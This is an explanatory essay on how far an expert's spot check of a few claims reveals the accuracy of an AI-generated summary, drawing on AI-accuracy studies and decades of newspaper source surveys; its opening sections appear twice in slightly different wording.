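# Judging AI-Generated Summaries by the Errors Experts Can Check

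## What can an expert learn from checking a few details?

An AI-generated summary is a short text in which a language model condenses a document, a set of web pages or a whole subject. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of writing to predict what comes next. People use these summaries to get through meeting transcripts and research literature, and often see them without asking for them. Google says its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, reach more than 2 billion people. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) repeat that figure in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*.

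Hardly anyone can check a whole summary, but many readers can check part of it. Someone who attended the meeting or treats the disease will recognise some statements as right and others as wrong, but won't be able to judge the rest. The question of how much evidence such a spot check provides about the unchecked statements is older than AI. Since 1936, researchers have asked people named in newspaper stories to mark the mistakes, and the novelist Michael Crichton coined "Gell-Mann amnesia" for what happens when readers find a story on their own field full of errors and then believe the next page.

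Suppose a midwife worked for years on the maternity ward of a small-town hospital, until the ward closed. She reads an AI-generated summary of the closure that makes 40 separate statements. She can check 10 of them from her own knowledge, and 2 of those, the month of the closure and the number of beds, are wrong. She has no independent knowledge of the other 30, which concern the hospital's finances, the health ministry's reasons and what happened to births in the region afterwards. How far should she believe them?

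### Claims and error rates

A claim is one statement that can be true or false by itself. "The ward had 12 beds and closed in March" contains two claims. Researchers who check many summaries therefore start by splitting them into claims. Xu and colleagues collected 7,583 AI Overviews in spring 2026 and had a language model split compound sentences into single facts, replace pronouns with names and remove repetitions. This left an average of 12.9 claims per summary.

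*DecMetrics* (2025), a paper on how to score the splitting of text into claims, points out that the same text gets a different accuracy score when someone divides it into a different number of claims. If the midwife's summary repeats the wrong month in three sentences, the mistake can count as one error or three. Splitting software also misses facts. Two people who went through 100 of the Google summaries by hand found 273 facts that the software had left out, compared with 1,379 claims that it had extracted.

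Two different rates come out of this kind of counting:

- The **claim error rate** is the share of claims that are wrong. Among the claims the midwife checked, it is 2 in 10.
- The **summary error rate** is the share of summaries with at least one error. If she read ten summaries and found a mistake in six of them, it would be 6 in 10.

The error rate per claim and the error rate per summary can differ widely for the same set of texts. Xu and colleagues compared 98,020 claims with the pages that the summaries cited and found no clear support for 11.0% of them, yet only 41.9% of the summaries had support for every claim. Quoting only the first figure would make the product look better than quoting only the second. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), reported at least one significant issue in almost half of more than 3,000 AI answers. That is an error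 rate per summary, and it doesn't show what share of the individual statements was wrong.

The Google figures measure whether the cited pages support a claim, not whether the claim is true. For 4.1% of the claims, a cited page contradicted the summary or the cited pages disagreed with each other. For another 7.0%, no cited page that the researchers could retrieve mentioned the matter. Some of those claims were probably correct. A weather summary can give the right temperature but look unsupported a day later because the forecast page has changed. A cited page can also support a claim and be wrong itself.

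Neither rate measures whether the reader has understood what happened. Detail accuracy is how many of the particular claims are right, which here is 8 of the midwife's 10. Broad-story accuracy is whether a reader comes away with the right main conclusion, such as that the ward closed because the hospital could not find staff, not because births had fallen. A summary can get the month wrong and the reason right, or the other way round. It can also leave out the main event, which gives a checker no false sentence to mark. *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Kohno, 2026) describes an experiment in which most of the summaries that language models wrote of videos omitted the most central event.

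### How a summary comes about, and where errors enter

A language model writes a summary piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text it has so far. The facts can come from three places. The user may supply a document, which becomes part of that text. The system may search the web and add the pages it finds. Or the model may have only its "memory", the traces its training text left in its internal numbers. Many summaries mix these sources, and the reader usually can't tell which sentence came from which.

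A system that searches the web can fail before it starts writing, because it has to compose queries, choose among the results, open some pages and decide when it has enough. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined step-by-step logs of such systems, using GPT-5 to sort the failures. On one set of 100 search tasks, an agent built on GPT-5-mini stopped looking too early in 75, while one built on MiroThinker-30B did so once. Even when the search succeeds, the page it finds can be unreliable. Shao (2025) introduces the subject in *New sources of inaccuracy?* with a case from February 2025, when a Google AI Overview presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers.

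Agents can make mistakes in reading sources as well as in finding them. Yu and colleagues found that some agents relied on the two-line snippets in the search results without opening the page, and some retrieved text containing the answer but did not use it. Supplying a document removes the need to search, but an agent can still fail to read it properly.

When writing the report, the model may fill gaps in the evidence from memory. One of the two report-writing systems in the same study put weakly supported material into 80 of 100 reports, and the other did so in 25. The second system drifted away from the assignment in 51 reports, compared with 7 for the first. Newer models have since overtaken the ones these systems ran on, so the numbers will have changed. My guess is that the unevenness between kinds of error will last longer than these particular numbers.

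## What can an expert learn from checking a few details?

An AI-generated summary is a short text in which a language model condenses a document, a set of web pages or a whole subject. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of writing to predict what comes next. People use these summaries to get through meeting transcripts and research literature, and often see them without asking for them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites Google's figure of more than 2 billion users for AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results.

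Hardly anyone can check a whole summary, but many readers can check part of it. Someone who attended the meeting or treats the disease can tell whether some statements are right or wrong, but can't judge the rest. Checking only some of the statements is called a spot check, and the question of how much it reveals about the unchecked ones is older than AI. Since 1936, researchers have asked people named in newspaper stories to mark the mistakes. The novelist Michael Crichton coined the term "Gell-Mann amnesia" for what happens when readers find a story on their own field full of errors and then believe the stories on the next page.

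In an invented example, a midwife who worked for years on the maternity ward of a small-town hospital, until the ward closed, reads an AI-generated summary about the closure. The summary makes 40 separate statements. She can check 10 of them from her own knowledge, and 2 of those, the month of the closure and the number of beds, are wrong. She has no independent knowledge of the other 30, which concern the hospital's finances, the health ministry's reasons and what happened to births in the region afterwards. How far should she believe those 30?

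### Claims and error rates

A claim is one statement that can be true or false by itself. "The ward had 12 beds and closed in March" contains two claims. Researchers who check many summaries therefore start by splitting them into claims. Xu and colleagues collected 7,583 AI Overviews in spring 2026 and had a language model split compound sentences into single facts, replace pronouns with names and remove repetitions. This left an average of 12.9 claims per summary.

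*DecMetrics* (2025), a paper on how to score methods of splitting text into claims, points out that a text's accuracy score changes with the number of claims it is split into. If the midwife's summary repeats the wrong month in three sentences, one way of splitting it could give one error and another could give three. The software that splits the text also misses some facts. When two people checked 100 of the Google summaries by hand, they found 273 facts that it had left out, compared with 1,379 claims that it had extracted.

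The claim error rate is the share of claims that are wrong. Among the claims the midwife checked, it was 2 in 10. The summary error rate is the share of summaries with at least one error. If she read ten summaries and found a mistake in six, the summary error rate would be 6 in 10.

These rates can differ widely for the same texts. Xu and colleagues compared 98,020 claims with the pages that the summaries cited and found that 11.0% lacked support. Yet only 41.9% of the summaries had support for every claim. A defender of the product could accurately quote the 11%, and a critic could accurately quote the 58% of summaries with at least one unsupported claim. The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reported at least one significant issue in almost half of more than 3,000 AI answers. That is a summary error rate, and it does not show what share of the individual statements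 was wrong.

The Google figures measure whether the cited pages support a claim, which is not quite the same as whether the claim is true. For 4.1% of the claims, a cited page contradicted the summary or the cited pages disagreed with each other. For another 7.0%, the researchers found no mention of the claim's subject in any cited page they could retrieve. Some of those claims were probably correct. For example, a weather summary can give the right temperature but look unsupported a day later because the forecast page has changed. A page can also support a claim and be wrong itself.

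Neither rate shows whether the reader has understood what happened. Detail accuracy is the share of individual claims that are right, which is 8 of 10 for the midwife. Broad-story accuracy is whether a reader comes away with the right main conclusion, for instance that the ward closed because the hospital could not find staff and not because births had fallen. A summary can get the month wrong and the reason right, or the other way round. It can also leave out the main point, which gives a checker no false sentence to mark. Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, had language models summarise videos, and most of the summaries omitted the most central event.

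### How a summary comes about, and where errors enter

A language model writes a summary piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of all the text before it. The facts can come from a document the user supplies, web pages the system retrieves, or "memory", meaning the traces that the training text left in the model's internal numbers. Many summaries mix these sources, and the reader usually can't tell which source a sentence came from.

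An AI system that searches the web can make mistakes before it starts writing. It has to compose queries, choose among the results, open some pages and decide when it has enough. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, examined step-by-step logs of such systems and used GPT-5 to sort the failures. On one set of 100 search tasks, an agent built on GPT-5-mini stopped searching too early in 75, while an agent built on MiroThinker-30B did so in one. Even when the search works, the page it finds may be unreliable. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, recalls a Google AI Overview that presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers.

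Agents can also fail to read what a search returns. Yu and colleagues found that some agents relied on search-result snippets without opening the page, and some retrieved useful evidence but did not use it. Supplying the document removes the need to search, but the model can still overlook the relevant paragraph.

When the model then writes the report, it may fill gaps in the evidence from memory. Yu and colleagues examined two report-writing systems and found that Step Deep Research put weakly supported material into 80 of 100 reports and Open Deep Research into 25. But Open Deep Research drifted away from the assignment in 51 reports, compared with 7 for Step Deep Research. Newer models have overtaken the ones in these systems, so the numbers will have changed, but there is no obvious reason to expect all systems to fail in the same way now.

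*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, examines why memory in particular produces confident mistakes. They asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A birthday, like the number of beds on a small-town ward, follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues prove a rough lower bound on errors for such facts: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from its initial training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to hold back when it doesn't know, but most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing improves a model's score.

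False statements can also spread from early steps into later ones, which *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) identifies as one cause of failure in the six research agents it studied. One inaccurate page used early on can lead to several wrong claims in the finished text, all consistent with each other.

### How far the result might reach

Extrapolation here means estimating the accuracy of unchecked claims from that of checked ones. The midwife could try this at three increasing distances from the checked claims, each requiring a stronger assumption than the last.

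The other 30 claims in the same summary are the closest to the 10 she checked. The same system wrote all 40 in response to the same request, so she has to assume only that her 10 resemble the others. That assumption could fail, because her 10 might come from one local newspaper article and the financial claims from an audited report.

Next week she might ask the same system about maternity closures across the region and judge that summary partly by the same two errors. She would then also be assuming that the system performs about equally well from one text to the next. CJR's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025) gives a reason for doubt. The journalist Hilke Schellmann and a team of academics and reporters had four chatbots summarise local government meetings, running each request five times. The short summaries, of about 200 words, contained almost no invented facts, and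 three of the four chatbots beat the human-written versions. The long summaries, of about 500 words, contained only about half the facts in the human ones, and more inventions. The same chatbots had worked from the same transcripts, with only the requested length and the wording of the request changed. Jeremy Merrill, a *Washington Post* journalist who used to spot-check AI tools for his data projects, told Schellmann why he had found the method inadequate: "Is it 60 percent accurate? Seventy? Ninety-five? You just don't know."

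Where a model gets its facts can matter as much. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested models separately on supplied documents, web search and memory. OpenAI's o3 scored well above Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from memory (57% against 31%) and with search (75% against 60%), but on staying faithful to a supplied document, o3 scored 36% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 70%. The tests differ in difficulty, so o3's three scores can't be compared directly, but that difference would not easily explain why the two models' ranking reversed. A reader who had judged o3 by its answers from memory would have misjudged its document summaries.

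The midwife extrapolates furthest when she judges a summary of a subject she doesn't know at all. Suppose she has caught two errors about her ward and then asks for a summary of pension law. To judge the new summary by those errors, she has to assume that accuracy carries over from one field to another. People care most about this case, because a summary is most useful where the reader knows least. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 6,000 questions from six fields, without documents or search. No model was the most reliable in every field. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. All of these are last year's models, and a ranking doesn't show how much any one model's reliability varies between fields.

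The differences between topics look smaller for a single product that works from web pages. Xu and colleagues found support for 95% of claims in health summaries and 77% in those on jobs and education, but much of that gap came from pages that change by the minute, such as school-closure notices. Without the queries involving those pages, the share of supported claims was between 86% and 95% for 18 of the 19 topics.

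People readily generalise from one answer to another, but not always well. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, showed people how a model had answered one question and asked whether this changed their expectations about another. For most randomly chosen pairs it did not. Where people did generalise, they followed consistent patterns, and in settings where mistakes have serious consequences they ended up overconfident about the largest models. The patterns make sense for human experts, who seldom master multivariable calculus but fail at single-variable calculus, but a model could do exactly that. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reviews evidence that distrust also spreads, so that one poorly performing algorithm makes people less willing to use unrelated ones.

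### Two wrong out of ten

A fifth of the claims that the midwife checked are wrong. We could infer the same error rate for the other 30 only if quite a few assumptions held.

The midwife's verdicts would have to be correct. First-hand knowledge is good evidence, but reading the summary can distort it. In Kohno's experiment, people watched a video of a car hitting a pedestrian and later read an AI-generated summary of it. *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reports that accuracy fell from 84% to 45% when the summary was misleading. If the midwife reads the summary before recalling the events herself, she may absorb an error and approve it, and the true number of errors among her 10 details would then be higher than 2.

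The 10 claims would also have to be a fair sample of the 40, but they weren't drawn at random. They are the ones she happened to know about from her work. Few people ever wrote these local facts down, so a model is likely to get them wrong from memory, and an error rate of a fifth may be too high for well-documented national figures. But her 10 are simple facts about dates and beds, while the other 30 include claims about why a ministry acted as it did, which are easier to get subtly wrong. It isn't clear in advance which effect is larger. "Wrong" would also have to mean the same thing in both groups, and it is harder to mark a distorted motive as wrong than an incorrect month.

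An expert who checks 10 claims in a summary and finds two wrong has only weak evidence that about 20% of all its claims are wrong, because luck can easily affect a sample that small. One different verdict would have changed the error rate to 10% or 30%.

The errors would have to be independent. If the month and the number of beds both came from one outdated web page, she has found one fault, and it could affect none of the other 30 claims or most of them, depending on how many rest on that page. Xu and colleagues found both extremes in the Google data. Of the 7,491 summaries they could verify, 3,141 had support for every claim and 64 had support for none.

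Even if all of this held, the conclusion would cover only the claims the summary makes. In CJR's test, ChatGPT-4o got fewer than 1% of its facts wrong, but a reader of its long summaries could still have missed much of what happened at the meeting.

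## How have researchers measured errors in newspapers?

One midwife with ten verdicts can't settle much. If thousands of people in her position each checked one text about something they knew first-hand, and all used the same form, much of the luck in each small check would cancel out. The newspaper studies that began in 1936, known as source surveys, work this way. (A "source" in this section is a person who gave a reporter information, not a document.)

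### Sending the story back

Mitchell Charnley, a journalist turned academic, wanted to test a common complaint of his day, that "the newspaper is always wrong". He clipped 1,000 items from three Minneapolis dailies and mailed them to people named in the stories. Later researchers changed only the details of his method. Porlezza (2019), in *Accuracy in Journalism*, attributes its long use partly to its simplicity.

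Scott Maier and Philip Meyer, two American journalism professors, ran the largest survey of this kind in the early 2000s. Their researchers clipped every locally produced story with a reporter's name on it from each newspaper's front, metro, business and lifestyle sections until they had 400 per paper. They skipped sports, columns, reviews and editorials. Taking every eligible story in order meant nobody could pick out the ones that looked doubtful. Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected* (2007) adds that the researchers mailed nothing until they had collected all the stories, because reporters who knew someone was checking their work might have taken more care.

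For each story, the researchers looked for the first person mentioned who had witnessed or taken part in the event. They searched the web for that person's address and followed up by phone or email when it was missing or wrong.

Researchers sent the chosen source a questionnaire about the story, with a list of possible errors to tick. Tillinghast (1982), in *Source Control and Evaluation of Newspaper Inaccuracies*, gives the traditional list of 14: omissions, underemphasis, overemphasis, misquotations, faulty headlines, spellings, names, ages, other numbers, titles, addresses, other locations, times, and dates. The list probably affects the result, since a source may not think of a missing fact as an error until they see omissions listed on the form. Maier and Meyer also asked sources to rate the severity of each error from 1 to 7 and, if they hadn't complained to the newspaper, to say why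 not.

Many people ignore a questionnaire the first time. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) reports that 68% of the American sources replied after an email invitation, a reminder postcard and three mailings of the questionnaire.

In the summer of 1980, Tillinghast mailed 496 stories from two San Jose newspapers to the people used as sources in them and got 270 back. *Newspaper Errors* (Tillinghast, 1982) reports that the sources marked 246 errors and found at least one in 47% of the stories. Dividing 246 by 270 gives 0.91 errors per story.

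The 47% is the newspaper equivalent of a summary error rate. The survey doesn't give a claim error rate because it counted errors but not claims. If a source could judge 20 claims in a typical story (an invented number), 0.91 errors would mean that fewer than 5% of those claims were wrong. The share of stories with an error also depends on story length. Sources marked errors in 40% of the San Jose stories shorter than 10 column inches and in 63% of those longer than 20. A checker has fewer chances to find a mistake in a 200-word AI summary than in a newspaper feature, so comparing the two by the share of texts with an error will usually favor the summary.

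### From 46% to 61%

Maier's 2005 paper *Accuracy Matters* collected the results of the main surveys in one table, which the journalist Jonathan Stray reproduces. The version below adds a column of newspapers.

| Survey | Newspapers | Stories returned | Errors per story | Stories with any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charnley, 1936 | Three Minneapolis dailies | 591 | 0.77 | 46% |
| Brown, 1965 | 42 Oklahoma weeklies | 143 | 0.86 | 41% |
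| Berry, 1967 | Three dailies in the San Francisco Bay Area | 270 | 1.52 | 54% |
| Blankenburg, 1968 | One rural and one suburban West Coast daily | 332 | 1.17 | 60% |
| Marshall, 1974 | Two Tucson newspapers | 267 | 1.12 | 52% |
| Tillinghast, 1980 | Two San Jose dailies | 270 | 0.91 | 47% |
| Maier, 1999 | One daily in Raleigh, North Carolina | 286 | 1.13 | 55% |
| Maier and Meyer, 2005 | 14 US dailies | 3,287 | 1.36 | 61% |

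*Newspaper Errors* (Solomon, 2002), a radio report, gave a different figure, 59%, for what seems to be the same Raleigh survey.

The European Journalism Observatory's *More errors in US newspapers* (2006) compared Charnley's 46% with Maier's 61% and concluded that American journalists had become more prone to error. It also described the whole 61% as factual inaccuracies. Stray instead used the 48% of stories in Maier's survey that had an objective error (a mistake of fact, such as a wrong name or date), and concluded that the rate had held about steady for seven decades.

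Stray's comparison is the less fair of the two, because the earlier rates weren't limited to plain facts. Charnley's sources most often reported errors of "meaning", and 63% of the errors in San Jose were subjective, such as omissions and distorted emphasis. But the Observatory's conclusion doesn't follow either. Blankenburg had already found errors in 60% of stories in 1968, and each survey covered different newspapers. Within Maier's survey alone, the share of stories with a factual error ranged from 42% at one newspaper to 57% at another, a gap as wide as the whole rise since 1936. Brown's low rate may also reflect the type of newspaper surveyed, since weeklies have more time to get a story right.

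Maier and Meyer published somewhat different error rates from the same data. Porlezza and colleagues explain that Maier kept as closely as possible to the categories that Charnley and later researchers had used, so that the results would be comparable, while Meyer sorted objective and subjective errors differently for the book *The Vanishing Newspaper*. Such choices can matter a lot for misquotations, which sources found in 21% of the American stories. Berry had classed misquotations as objective errors, but Tillinghast moved them to the subjective group after finding that most of the specific complaints concerned judgement. A story whose only fault was a misquotation would therefore contain a factual error under Berry's classification but not under Tillinghast's.

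Moving an error from one group to the other changes the rate for each group but not the share of stories with any error, so classification may not explain every difference between the published figures. In Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, Maier gave an overall rate of "over 59 percent" for 22 newspapers, while the 61% figure covers 14 of them. The project included more newspapers than the 2005 paper did. Carolina Data Desk's *Status Report* (2004) lists completed surveys for 22 newspapers in 20 cities. Anyone who quotes 59% or 61% should probably say which newspapers the figure covers and what counted as an error.

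Surveys of specialised reporting found many more errors than surveys of general news. Tillinghast reports that earlier studies found 0.75 to 1.5 errors per story in general news and 2.16 to 6.2 in specialised subjects such as science. Between 9% and 31% of the specialised stories were free of error. Reporters may make more mistakes about science, or scientists may be able to check more of a story about their research than a shopkeeper can of a story about a burglary. A survey can't separate these explanations unless it records how many claims each person was able to judge.

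The same difficulty will come up with AI summaries, where an expert who finds many errors may have a worse text or may just be better at spotting errors. San Jose is also an exception to the pattern. Sources there found errors in 32% of specialty stories, mostly about education and transport, compared with nearly 63% of general-interest stories.

### Switzerland, Italy and the people who didn't reply

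Almost all of this research was American until Porlezza and colleagues repeated it in 2008 with five regional dailies in Switzerland and five in Italy. They took 200 signed stories from each newspaper, left out wire-service copy, and surveyed no source more than once. They sent each source a copy of the story and a six-page questionnaire, then sent another questionnaire as a reminder to those who hadn't answered within two weeks. They had no time to send the second reminder that the American sources had received.

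| | Stories sent | Stories returned | Response rate | Stories with a factual error | Stories with a subjective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 1,000 | 504 | 50% | 60% | 56% |
| Italy | 1,000 | 154 | 15% | 52% | 56% |
| United States | 4,800 | 3,287 | 68% | 48% | 47% |

Chance doesn't easily explain the difference between the Swiss and American factual error rates. Much of it may come from headlines, which sources called wrong in 27% of the Swiss stories and 15% of the American ones. Porlezza and colleagues had expected more errors in both European countries than in the United States, and the most in Italy. They don't conclude that Swiss newspapers are less accurate than American ones, because they studied only five Swiss papers and Swiss sources may just be stricter. Swiss sources rated the errors they found as slightly less serious, which fits that explanation. Editing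 may also explain the difference, because at least two full-time editors traditionally check a story at an American newspaper, while European reporters tend to review each other's work.

The Italian figures are much less reliable because of non-response. A survey measures the error rate among stories whose sources replied. That rate applies to all the stories only if the ones whose sources didn't reply were, on average, equally accurate. Nobody knows whether they were, but it is possible to calculate how far off the result could be.

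The true rate of stories with factual errors in Italy could be anywhere from 8%, if all the sources who didn't reply had received stories without such errors, to 93%, if all of them had received stories with errors. The same calculation gives 30% to 80% for Switzerland and 33% to 65% for the United States. The usual margin of error for 154 replies, about 8 points either way, doesn't include this uncertainty because it accounts only for chance in drawing the sample.

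A milder assumption is that people with a faulty story were twice as likely to reply, perhaps because they were annoyed. If 35 of every 100 Italian stories contained a factual error, the survey would then have received 70 replies about faulty stories for every 65 about clean ones, which gives the 52% it reported. The Swiss 60% could likewise come from a true rate of 43%. The American result could not be overstated by that much, because more than 100% of the sources with faulty stories would have had to reply.

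The bias could also make the measured error rate too low. Maier found that many sources don't tell the newspaper about errors because they expect no result or fear reprisals, and such people may throw away a questionnaire too. One explanation Porlezza and colleagues suggest for the poor Italian response is that sources may have seen no practical benefit in taking part. If the most disillusioned sources were also those whose stories were least accurate, the true Italian rate would be higher than 52%.

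Non-response also changed which newspapers the study covered. The researchers had planned to include newspapers from the north and south of Italy, but only 5% of sources named in the Sicilian daily *Il Giornale di Sicilia* answered. They then replaced a second southern newspaper, *La Gazzetta del Mezzogiorno*, with *Il Secolo XIX* from Genoa. They call the Italian results exploratory and report them separately, which seems right. The replies show that Italian sources complain about much the same things as Swiss and American ones, most often misquotations and headlines, but they give little evidence of how often Italian newspapers err.

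Expert reviews of AI summaries can be biased in the same way. If reviewers choose which summaries to submit, they may be more likely to submit those with a memorable mistake.

### What became of the errors

Counting a newspaper's published corrections misses most of the errors that its sources report, though it takes much less work than surveying them. Maier searched ten of the newspapers for corrections of errors that sources had already marked. The study counted only objective errors and, as Jack Shafer noted in Slate, assumed that the sources were right about them. About 69% of 3,600 sources had replied, marking 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories. The newspapers had corrected 23 of those stories, or just under 2%. No newspaper had corrected more than 4.2%.

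Judged by the corrections these ten newspapers printed, about 1% of the returned stories contained errors. The sources reported errors in about half. Reporters dispute many of their sources' complaints, but even if half of the 1,220 stories that sources faulted had contained no real error, and all 23 corrections had been justified, the newspapers would have corrected fewer than 4% of the faulty stories.

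Only about one in ten sources who had found an error told the newspaper. Many thought the mistake was too small to matter. Others doubted that a correction would help or worried that the newspaper would hold a complaint against them, as Maier wrote in Nieman Reports. Sources said they had reported errors in 130 stories, but the newspapers corrected only four of those stories. Yet most American editors and reporters believed that a correction "always" follows a detected error, according to survey research that Maier cites.

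The corrected stories may not have been typical of the stories with errors. Newswatch reports that a correction seemed more likely when a story had many errors, had an especially bad one, or ran on the front page, but 23 corrections were too few to establish any of these patterns.

A newspaper can print more corrections without making more mistakes. *The New York Times* printed about one correction a day in 1982 and nearly nine a day in 2004. By then, every issue included a phone number and an email address for complaints. Shafer took the increase as a sign of rigour, which is at least as plausible as a ninefold increase in mistakes. The makers of an AI product would face the same ambiguity if they counted user complaints, and they would never hear about most errors if users are as reluctant to complain as newspaper sources are.

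### What a source can't see

Source surveys work best for checking facts about the source. People know how to spell their own names, what their job title is and, usually, roughly what they told a reporter. An outside fact-checker could not do better on these points without calling them. Source surveys can also check coverage of small local events that leave few records. Because researchers have kept the procedure much the same for decades, the results allow at least rough comparisons between newspapers.

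A source who unknowingly gave a reporter a wrong fact won't notice the error in the newspaper. In a study by Porlezza and colleagues, sources blamed the reporter's failure to understand the subject for errors in more than a quarter of the faulty stories, in both Switzerland and the United States. They blamed false information from a source in only 1.7% of the faulty Swiss stories and 0.9% of the American ones. Sources may really be that reliable, but the figures could also be low because sources have trouble noticing their own mistakes.

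In San Jose, sources marked errors in 42% of the stories that relied on one source and 52% of those that relied on several. Tillinghast links this difference to control, because a story's only source also decides what goes into it and can keep out contradictory views. Such a story may well be less accurate than one with four sources, even if its source marks fewer errors.

Each survey also asked only one person per story. If a newspaper had named the midwife in an article about her ward, she could have corrected the number of beds but would have missed an invented figure in the paragraph about hospital debt. The survey would then have counted the debt figure as correct, because it couldn't record "don't know" for each claim a source was unable to judge. The error rates could therefore be too low because sources miss errors, or too high because sources are too involved in the events to judge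 the reporting fairly, and these two biases would cancel out only by chance.

Researchers can sample only stories that name someone with first-hand knowledge, which excludes articles built on documents or anonymous informants. Maier's researchers and the Swiss and Italian team also kept to locally produced or signed stories, so they didn't count errors that newspapers copied from news agencies. Porlezza describes a German study in which about 90% of agency reports were accurate, but the errors in the rest went uncorrected and multiplied in later coverage. Marshall similarly found that the two competing newspapers in Tucson made the same mistakes.

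Researchers have tried to measure errors without relying on sources. In 1979, Kocher and Shaw proposed comparing each story with an official record chosen in advance, but many facts in news stories have no such record. MediaWell's *Measuring Media Accuracy* describes a newer approach by Kasper Welbers, who links newspaper coverage to databases of events. This can show how the news as a whole distorts reality, which no individual source could see.

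Porlezza and colleagues report that researchers in Ireland checked 54 newspaper items themselves in 2009 and found at least one error in 29 of them (54%). Sources had found errors at a similar rate in other countries, which is some reassurance that they don't invent most of their complaints. With only 54 items, though, the true rate could easily be 13 percentage points higher or lower.

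## What counts as an error, and who decides?

Every error rate from a source survey depends on the boxes that the form offers and on who decides to tick them. When Tillinghast showed San Jose reporters the boxes that their sources had ticked, the reporters rejected most of the complaints. Experts who review AI summaries work from different lists, but they disagree in much the same ways. ("Source" still means a person here. The text that an AI summary condenses or cites is "the document".)

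### Facts and judgements

Charnley's categories, such as spellings, titles and dates, were the factual items on the list of 14 that later surveys used. A source can settle most of these in a few words, for example by saying that the name is Jimenez, not Jiminez.

Fred Berry's 1967 survey introduced the distinction between objective errors, which are mistakes of fact, and subjective errors, which are faults of judgement. A story can have several subjective errors without containing a false sentence. Tillinghast recalls a story that mentioned a new school official's race near the top. The source called this overemphasis because it made race seem more important than the official's qualifications, but records could not settle whether the source was right.

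William Blankenburg noted that headlines and misquotations are hard to classify as either factual or subjective errors. Berry and Tillinghast agreed that faulty headlines were subjective but disagreed about misquotations, while Porlezza and colleagues list both as factual. In one San Jose complaint, a Ku Klux Klan member running for office agreed that "Klansman" and "candidate" were both accurate, but objected to a headline that joined them into "Klan candidate".

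The American survey of 14 newspapers has the fullest breakdown of errors. The table shows the most common types, plus wrong names for comparison. Sources rated severity from 1 (minor) to 7 (major).

| Type of error | Group | Share of stories | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential information missing | Subjective | 27.9% | 3.0 |
| Quotes distorted | Subjective | 21.3% | 2.9 |
| Misquoted | Factual | 21.0% | 3.0 |
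| Story sensationalised | Subjective | 18.3% | 3.2 |
| Headline wrong | Factual | 14.7% | 3.1 |
| Numbers wrong | Factual | 12.9% | 2.8 |
| Numbers misleading | Subjective | 12.7% | 3.1 |
| Story understated | Subjective | 10.6% | 2.9 |
| Misspelling | Factual | 10.0% | 1.9 |
| Name wrong | Factual | 3.4% | 3.1 |

The errors that are easiest to prove are mostly the rarer ones. Sources reported a wrong name in 3.4% of stories and a wrong date in 2.2%, but missing information in more than a quarter. An expert who checks only names and dates in a summary will miss most of what newspaper sources complained about. The severity ratings don't help much in choosing what to check, because the averages are nearly the same for every type of error except misspellings. The average of 3.0 for missing information could also combine minor omissions, such as a middle initial, with serious ones, such as a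 death.

The traditional list also has gaps. Steve Barkin and Mark Levy found that wrong descriptions and wrong explanations made up more than 32% of the objective errors in published corrections. Charnley's list has no separate category for either. A summary that called the midwife's ward an emergency department would be factually wrong, but the error would not be in a name, a number, a place or a date.

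Berry found that when reporters had more time, they made fewer objective errors but more subjective ones, so getting the facts right is weak evidence of sound judgement.

### What the San Jose reporters conceded

Most source surveys never ask the reporter, but Tillinghast had the 47 reporters who wrote the 270 stories in the survey fill in questionnaires about the specific complaints. Leaving out complaints about headlines, which reporters don't normally write, the reporters disputed 78% of the 200 complaints.

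The reporters accepted 46% of the sources' 84 complaints about objective errors and 5% of their 116 complaints about subjective errors, or about 39 factual mistakes and 6 faults of judgement. The sources counted an average of 0.74 errors per story, excluding headlines, while the reporters acknowledged about 0.17.

Reporters accepted about 20% of the complaints. Tillinghast mistakenly treats this as a share of stories, inferring that even reporters admit to mistakes in two of every ten. The accepted errors, about 45 in all, can have affected at most 45 of the 270 stories, or 17%, and fewer if some stories had several.

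Neither count is the true one. The reporters were judging their own work, and their willingness to admit a mistake varied with their age and work history. Those over 35 accepted 40% of the complaints against them, while younger reporters accepted 14%. Reporters who had worked for one or two newspapers accepted 47%, and those who had worked for more accepted 16%. Tillinghast argues that if the sources had been mistaken, reporters of all kinds would have disagreed with them about equally often. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, because each reporter judged different complaints, and those against older reporters may have been fairer.

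Reporters were asked about 44 disputed complaints. About 60% said the source was too involved in the events to see them clearly, and just under 40% thought the source might have a pet project to promote. Tillinghast concludes that much of what looks like error is a difference of opinion. That seems right for the subjective complaints, at least in the sense that nobody had a way to settle them. But more than half of the factual complaints were also disputed, and facts such as a street address are not matters of opinion.

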